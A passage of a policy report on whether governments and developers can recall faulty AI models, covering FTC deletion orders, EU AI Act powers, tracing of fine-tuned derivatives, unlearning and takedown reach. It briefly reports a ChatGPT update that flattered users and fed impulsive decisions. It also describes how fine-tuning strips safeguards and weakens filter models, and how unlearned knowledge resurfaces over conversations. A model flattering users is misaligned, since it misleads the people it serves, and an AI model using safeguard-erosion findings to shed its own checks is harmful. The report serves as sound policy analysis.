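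These orders show that an American agency can demand the destruction of a model without owning any right in it, but they depend on misconduct. A developer that obtained its data honestly and tested its model carefully might have done nothing unfair or deceptive, even if the model later proved dangerous. The process usually takes months or years, and the FTC generally has no power over nonprofit universities, which train many of the models built on federal grants.

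The FTC could be more useful against companies that misuse controlled public data. If a company trained a commercial model on genomic data without permission, the FTC might call this unfair to the people whose data it was. NIH's data terms would help show what those people had agreed to. But any FTC order would depend on the misuse of the data, not on whether the model was dangerous.

### The European Commission's power over general-purpose models

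Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model where "necessary and appropriate". It can also require the provider to reduce risk if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, which roughly means large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission can demand documents and access to the model to carry out the evaluation. Before acting, it may hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and it can make the provider's promises binding.

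The duties on providers began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission does not appear to have used its recall power so far.

It is uncertain how a recall would work for open-weight models. The EU AI Act defines a recall for AI systems, meaning finished products that contain a model, but not for models themselves. A provider could stop offering the weights in the EU and warn known users. It is much less clear what else the Commission could expect from a company that does not know who downloaded them.

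### Developers that acted on their own

Developers have withdrawn models without being ordered to, and the results depended heavily on who held the weights. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made ChatGPT's GPT-4o model so flattering that it encouraged users' doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about a day and required no action from users.

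In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2, a family of open-weight models, and took it down almost immediately, explaining that they had forgotten a required test for toxic outputs. By then people had downloaded the weights, and some soon put copies back online. The researchers had released the largest model, a fine-tune of one from the French company Mistral, under the Apache 2.0 licence, so users could lawfully keep and share it.

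Microsoft had every reason to cooperate but still could not complete the withdrawal, so a government order to the company would have achieved no more.

### Whether these powers reach other people's fine-tunes

Most of these powers work by giving an order to a company that the government can identify. The table compares them with march-in.

| Power | Trigger | Speed | Who must act | Consequence of refusing |
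|---|---|---|---|---|
| March-in (35 U.S.C. 203) | One of four statutory grounds | Refusals took four months to about four years | The patent's owner or exclusive licensee | The agency grants the licence itself |
| EU medicines law (Article 20 of Regulation 726/2004) | Safety concerns about an authorised drug | Ten days for Zinbryta | The holder of the authorisation | Further sales are illegal |
| US vehicle law (49 U.S.C. 30118–30120) | A safety-related defect | Five working days to report, 60 days to notify owners | The manufacturer | Fines of up to about $139 million for related violations |
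| Export controls (June 2026 order) | A national security risk | Less than 90 minutes | The company named in the letter | Criminal and civil penalties, which the letter threatened, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* |
| FTC Act, section 5 | Unfair or deceptive conduct | Usually months or years | The company named in the order | More than $50,000 per violation of the order |
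| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The Commission finds a measure necessary and appropriate | No fixed deadline | The model's provider | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

An order to the developer of a hosted model also stops any fine-tune that runs on the developer's servers and every product that sends requests to the model, without a legal claim against the people who made the fine-tunes. It does not cover a model that someone else has trained on the hosted model's outputs. The June letter named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so it would not have covered a separate model trained on answers from Fable 5's first three days.

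The export regulations mostly don't reach open-weight fine-tunes, because they exempt software that its owner has already made widely available, and published weights would have a strong claim to that exemption. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. A new statute might also be hard to defend in court. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate these models. Maldonado would therefore have any testing requirement for open weights apply before publication.

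The EU treats some people who fine-tune a general-purpose model as providers of that modified model. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this generally happens when the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Very few fine-tunes come close to that threshold, but even a small one can remove a model's safeguards. National authorities can still act against a dangerous product that contains such a fine-tune, but they would have to find each product separately.

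Under US vehicle law, when several manufacturers install the same defective part, the supplier must report the defect and each manufacturer must recall its own cars. The Takata airbag recalls worked this way across more than a dozen car brands. An equivalent rule for AI would require the developer of a faulty base model to notify the regulator and its known customers, and each company that fine-tuned the model to check and repair its own version. This would work for companies that license a model under contract, as the Energy Department's partners do, but the notice would not reach anyone who downloaded the weights anonymously.

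## Whether fine-tuned copies can be traced and fixed

The Takata recalls worked because each car maker knew which airbags it had installed. To recall a faulty open-weight model, an agency would first have to find out which other models came from it and who was running them, and no legal right supplies that information.

### How large model families get

Developers publish most open-weight models on Hugging Face, a website that anyone can upload to. It held just over 2 million public models in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026) and more than 3 million by December 2026, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026).

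The largest family descends from Qwen, a series of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Constellation Research, quoting Hugging Face's August report, gives 151,448 Qwen derivatives and says that 180 to 210 more appeared every day. At that rate the family would have passed 170,000 by the end of November, which fits the count that 凤凰网科技 reported. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*), possibly because it includes models on other sites. An agency recalling a Qwen model would start with estimates of the family's size that differ by a factor of almost two.

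Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped 1.86 million models by following the parent model each uploader named. Many families are wide and shallow, but some chains run to nearly 40 generations. IBM's Granite 3.1, a modest example, had 146 derivatives over five generations. Thirteen of its 18 direct children were quantised copies, which store each weight less precisely so the model can run on cheaper machines. These copies would probably keep most of the original's faults.

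This map leaves out any model whose uploader didn't name a parent. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) audited 1.92 million models and found a named base model for 29.6% of them and a named training dataset for only 7.1%. Some of the models without a named base are originals that have no parent, but nobody knows how many. Derivatives are also less thoroughly documented than their parents. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's description is about twice as long as its child's, and that software wrote at least part of the description for about 30% of derivatives.

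In a survey reported in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), 36% of people who publish models and 22% of people who use them cited missing links to parent models as an obstacle to tracing.

A fine-tuned model's base model may also be foreign. Most American open models above 100 billion parameters released in early 2026 were built on Chinese ones, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a machine-drafted digest of the August report. If the fault came from the base model, the company best able to explain it might be outside American jurisdiction.

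### Licence terms that disappear

A flow-down clause works only if each person who passes on a model also passes on the terms, which people often fail to do on public repositories. Laufer and colleagues compared licences across 320,065 parent-child pairs and found that the child had a different licence, usually a looser one, in 15% of them. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who shares a derivative to include the agreement. When the licence changes, it most often becomes Apache 2.0 or MIT, and neither contains Gemma's restrictions on use.

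The losses are greater over longer chains. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application. In chains where all three had a known licence, permissive terms survived from end to end 95.1% of the time, but every type of licence with heavier obligations survived less than 7% of the time. Licences written for AI models, which may forbid uses such as surveillance, passed from model to application in 4.2% of cases. The code-writing model StarCoder has such a licence, but 314 of its 321 downstream applications with a known licence had dropped it.

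These studies tracked licence labels, and a wrong label doesn't free anyone from the original licence. The second study also covers only popular models that name their training data, which may be labelled better or worse than the rest. Still, users would have to learn about a safety clause from the same labels. A programmer using a copy three steps removed from the original might see "Apache 2.0" on its page and not know about a duty to stop using a recalled version.

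### Linking a fine-tune to its parent

When the labels are missing or wrong, an investigator can compare the models themselves. The best method depends on what the investigator can see.

An investigator who has both models' weights can first check that the models have the same architecture and size, then measure how much the weights differ. A fine-tuned model starts as an exact copy of its parent, and its weights usually change only a little. Models trained separately start from different random numbers, so their finished weights have little in common. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) presents a statistical test, based on this difference, of whether two models were trained separately.

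Comparing weights to trace a copy doesn't work if the suspect model's operator keeps its weights on a private server. It also misses a model trained from scratch on another model's outputs, because the two share no weights.

An investigator who can only send prompts can check how often two models choose the same next word. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) compares how often the suspect model agrees with its possible parent and how often models known to be unrelated do. If the suspect agrees much more often, it is probably a descendant. In tests on more than 600 models, the method found 80–90% of the real derivatives, and 90–95% of the models it flagged were real derivatives.

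Those results would be worse in a search of a whole repository. Suppose 3,000 of 3 million models descend from a faulty base, and a test catches 85% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag 2,550 real derivatives and about 30,000 other models. Checking architecture and size first would remove many of the false matches, but the investigator would still need a second test.

Models can also resemble each other without sharing a base model. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compared models' internal responses to 250 factual prompts and scored the overlap from 0 to 1. Fine-tunes of the same base scored 0.39, and models with no known relationship scored 0.22, but models trained separately on identical data scored 0.48. After correcting for shared vocabulary, the separately trained models scored 0.35 and the fine-tunes 0.33. If two laboratories each trained a model from scratch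 on the same federal dataset, the models could therefore be mistaken for fine-tunes of the same base.

The method had successes too. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, made five models by training existing base models on the outputs of its R1 model, and the method ranked the correct base first or second for all five. It also recognised heavily compressed copies, but only narrowly. These copies scored 0.82 to 0.85 against their originals, while the most similar pair of different models scored 0.81.

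**Finding the direction.** Similarity is the same both ways, so it can't show which of two models came first. The order matters for a recall because a parent's fault passes to its children and not back. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, use the fact that fine-tuning on a task makes a model assign a higher probability to correct answers on that task, and that its children inherit the improvement. For each task τ, they compare a possible parent f with a model m:

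δ_τ(f → m) = the average of (S_m − S_f) over the task's examples

S is the average log-probability per token that a model gives to the correct answer. Suppose someone fine-tunes model A on medical questions to make B, then fine-tunes B on legal questions to make C. C has a higher S than A on both medical and legal questions, but a higher S than B only on legal questions, so B is its parent. C can't be the parent of B, because S on legal questions would fall from parent to copy.

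The researchers tested the method on 25 small model families. It identified the right parent 74% of the time, while guessing would be right about 17% of the time in most of the families. But the researchers supplied the actual training examples, identified the original base model and every task, and included every member of each family. They also left out merged models, which have more than one parent. An investigator working from a public repository would have few of these advantages.

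Developers can make copies of a model easier to trace by giving it a fingerprint before release. They train the model to give an unusual answer to a secret prompt, and anyone who knows the prompt can then try it on a suspect model, even one on a private server. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) says that a fingerprint must be absent from unrelated models and must remain in derivatives after people modify them. The second requirement is harder to meet because later training or merging can weaken the fingerprint. This method also can't help trace the many models that developers have already released without a fingerprint.

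Fingerprints would probably be most useful for weights that a developer shares under contract. The developer could give each partner a copy with a different mark, then trace a leaked copy to the partner it came from. In the earlier catalyst example, the company could have learned this way that the reposted files came from the startup.

None of these tests is accurate enough for an agency to order a withdrawal based on a match alone, but the agency can use matches to draw up a shortlist and then test each model on it for the fault itself. Models matched by mistake would pass, as would fine-tuned copies that no longer have the fault.

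### Proving what a model was trained on

It is much harder to show that a model learned from a particular dataset. An agency relying on data-access terms, as NIH does, might need that proof.

The usual way to test whether a model was trained on a document is membership inference, which checks whether the document is unusually predictable to the model. However, some documents are predictable to any model. Researchers have also overestimated how well the tests work, because many benchmarks compare documents from before a model's training with documents written later. A test can do well on these benchmarks by detecting a document's age. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) cites work in which simple classifiers that made no use of the model beat the best published tests on such benchmarks. *Excess Separability* (2026) concludes from similar studies that the real signal is small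 when the two groups of documents are properly comparable.

Detection also depends on how much data the model was trained on. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports that the standard test starts to fail for an average example once the training data is too large for the model. With less data, the test could score as high as 0.97, even when the model could not reproduce any of the text. An agency therefore has a better chance of detecting a small controlled dataset in a model fine-tuned on it than in one pre-trained on trillions of words that included it.

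It is easier to test whether a model was trained on a whole dataset than on a single record, because weak signals from many records can add up to a strong one. The test requires similar data that the model has never seen, which outsiders often can't get. An agency that controls the data could randomly withhold a small part of each dataset from all users. If a model later predicted the released records better than the withheld ones, the agency would have good evidence that someone had trained it on the released records.

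*STAMP Your Content* (2025) describes another way for publishers to check whether a model trained on their text. The publisher writes several versions of a document, each with a hidden statistical mark, and releases only one. If a model consistently assigns a higher probability to the released version than to the private ones, it has probably trained on the released one. This could work for a federal report, but an agency can't change a gene sequence or a temperature reading without corrupting the data.

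Even a convincing test result may not show where the developer got the data, because people copy public data widely. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) deals with the confusion that near-copies cause. Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025), in *What Really is a Member?*, showed that someone who plants material in the training data can make existing tests do worse than chance. A developer could raise these doubts in court, so training logs would be much better evidence than any test of the finished model. The Energy Department's data use agreement requires such logs.

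### Why repairing a base model leaves its fine-tunes broken

A fine-tune is a separate file with its own weights, so repairing the original model doesn't change it. Whoever made the fine-tune would have to download the repaired base, repeat the training and test the result. They may no longer have the training data or want to do the work. An adapter is a partial exception because it runs on top of the base model, so its user could switch to the repaired base. But the adapter was trained with the old weights and might behave badly with the new ones.

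Flaws pass to fine-tuned copies more reliably than safeguards do. Ogawa and colleagues cite experiments in which prompts designed to make a base model misbehave worked better on its fine-tuned copies than prompts designed for unrelated models did. Fine-tuning often weakens safeguards and can remove them even when the new data contains nothing harmful, as Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They think most well-meaning developers don't know this has happened to their models.

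Fine-tuning can also weaken the filters around a model. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) examined filters that are themselves AI models. After harmless fine-tuning, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 9.2% to 17.1%. The increase ranged from about 3 percentage points on one benchmark to 13 on another. *Accidental Vulnerability* (2025) is more reassuring. It found that resistance to attack rose and fell during fine-tuning without a consistent trend, and that other bad behaviour, such as toxicity, hardly increased.

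An agency therefore can't assume that a fine-tuned model is either as safe as its parent or less safe. It would have to test each one, and test results are unstable. Fraser and colleagues found that safety scores varied surprisingly with trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup. An agency that tested a model only once could easily pass an unsafe model or fail a safe one, so it should repeat each test and publish the spread of results.

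*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) proposes a patch, which doesn't require retraining, for fine-tuned models that have lost their safeguards. The researchers found about 2,700 labelled derivatives of four small base models and evaluated the patch on 14 models from two families. A patch like this could save a fine-tuner days of work, but someone has to apply it to each model, and a person who removed the safeguards on purpose would not do that.

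### Removing dangerous knowledge

Some faults come from dangerous information in a model's training data, such as how to make a pathogen. The surest repair is to retrain the model from scratch without that information, but few developers could afford to do this for a leading system. A cheaper approach is machine unlearning, in which developers train the existing model a little further to remove the information.

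Most current unlearning methods don't hold up well. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) examined the internals of models after unlearning and found that the methods tended to hide knowledge without erasing it. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, found that information that seemed gone when a model was asked a single question often came back over a conversation. Stronger unlearning looked better in their tests, but often only because the model's answers had become rigid. Later training can also undo unlearning, and *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) reports that training on related material undoes more of it than training on other material.

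*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) provides the best evidence that knowledge removed from a model can stay removed. After its method removed a set of facts, models answered only 3% of questions about them correctly, even after ordinary further training. In a harder test, the researchers retrained a model on some of the forgotten topics and asked it about others. It answered 5% correctly after 200 training steps and 15% after 1,000. This is a large improvement, but a few facts are much easier to remove than a whole field like virology, and recovering 15% of the steps for making a weapon could still be too much.

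BSA's claim that nobody can feasibly remove data from a trained model is still mostly right, which helps explain why the FTC had whole models deleted. Unlearning is more promising for a hosted model, because the operator controls further training and can add filters to catch what unlearning missed. If the weights are open, anyone who fine-tunes the repaired model may accidentally restore the removed knowledge.

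### What a takedown can reach

After an agency identifies the faulty models, it still has to reach the people using them. How many it can reach depends mainly on where the weights are stored.

| Where the model runs | Who can act | What they can do | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| On an operator's servers | The operator | Repair, filter or switch off the model for every user at once | Affect copies that others hold |
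| On machines that load it from a repository | The repository | Remove the listing, which stops new downloads | Remove copies made earlier or posted elsewhere |
| On machines with saved weights | Each holder | Delete or replace the file after a warning | Be compelled to act if nobody knows who they are |

Hugging Face could quickly stop most new downloads of a faulty model by removing the most popular versions first, because downloads are very concentrated. The AI Wire reports that 1.5% of the site's listings account for 99.2% of downloads. The original developer could not do this alone. Qwen, for example, had published only 54 of the 28,531 copies of its models in a format popular for running models on ordinary computers.

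Taking down a model or dataset does not delete the copies people already have. In 2023 a Danish rights group forced the withdrawal of Books3, a dataset of 196,640 pirated books, but several companies had already trained models on it.

Warnings can reach further than takedowns. Jewitt and colleagues searched public code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to find applications that use particular models. They found one small language model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, in 1,656 applications. An agency or developer could run the same search during a recall and write to each project. The search would miss private software, which probably includes most of what hospitals and banks run.

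A simple example shows how much use an order might stop. **The figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured these shares.** Suppose a faulty open-weight model and its derivatives handle a million requests a day:

| Where requests run | Requests a day | Share the order reaches | Requests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted services | 500,000 | 90% | 450,000 |
| Machines that load the model from a repository each time they start | 150,000 | 60% | 90,000 |
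| Machines with saved weights | 350,000 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 54% | 540,000 |

Taking down the listings alone would stop only 9% of requests, so the agency should contact the hosting companies first. The result depends heavily on the kind of model. If people ran a smaller model mostly on their own machines, with 10% of requests on hosted services, 20% on machines that load it from a repository and 70% on saved copies, the same order would stop 21% of requests.

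How much those percentages matter depends on the fault. If a model misreads chest scans, nearly everyone using it would want to know, and many people with saved copies would replace them after a warning. If 40% of those people did so in the first example, the share of requests stopped would rise from 54% to 68%. If the model gives instructions for a nerve agent, the few people who want those instructions have a strong reason to keep a saved copy, so the order could stop most of the model's use while hardly reducing the danger.
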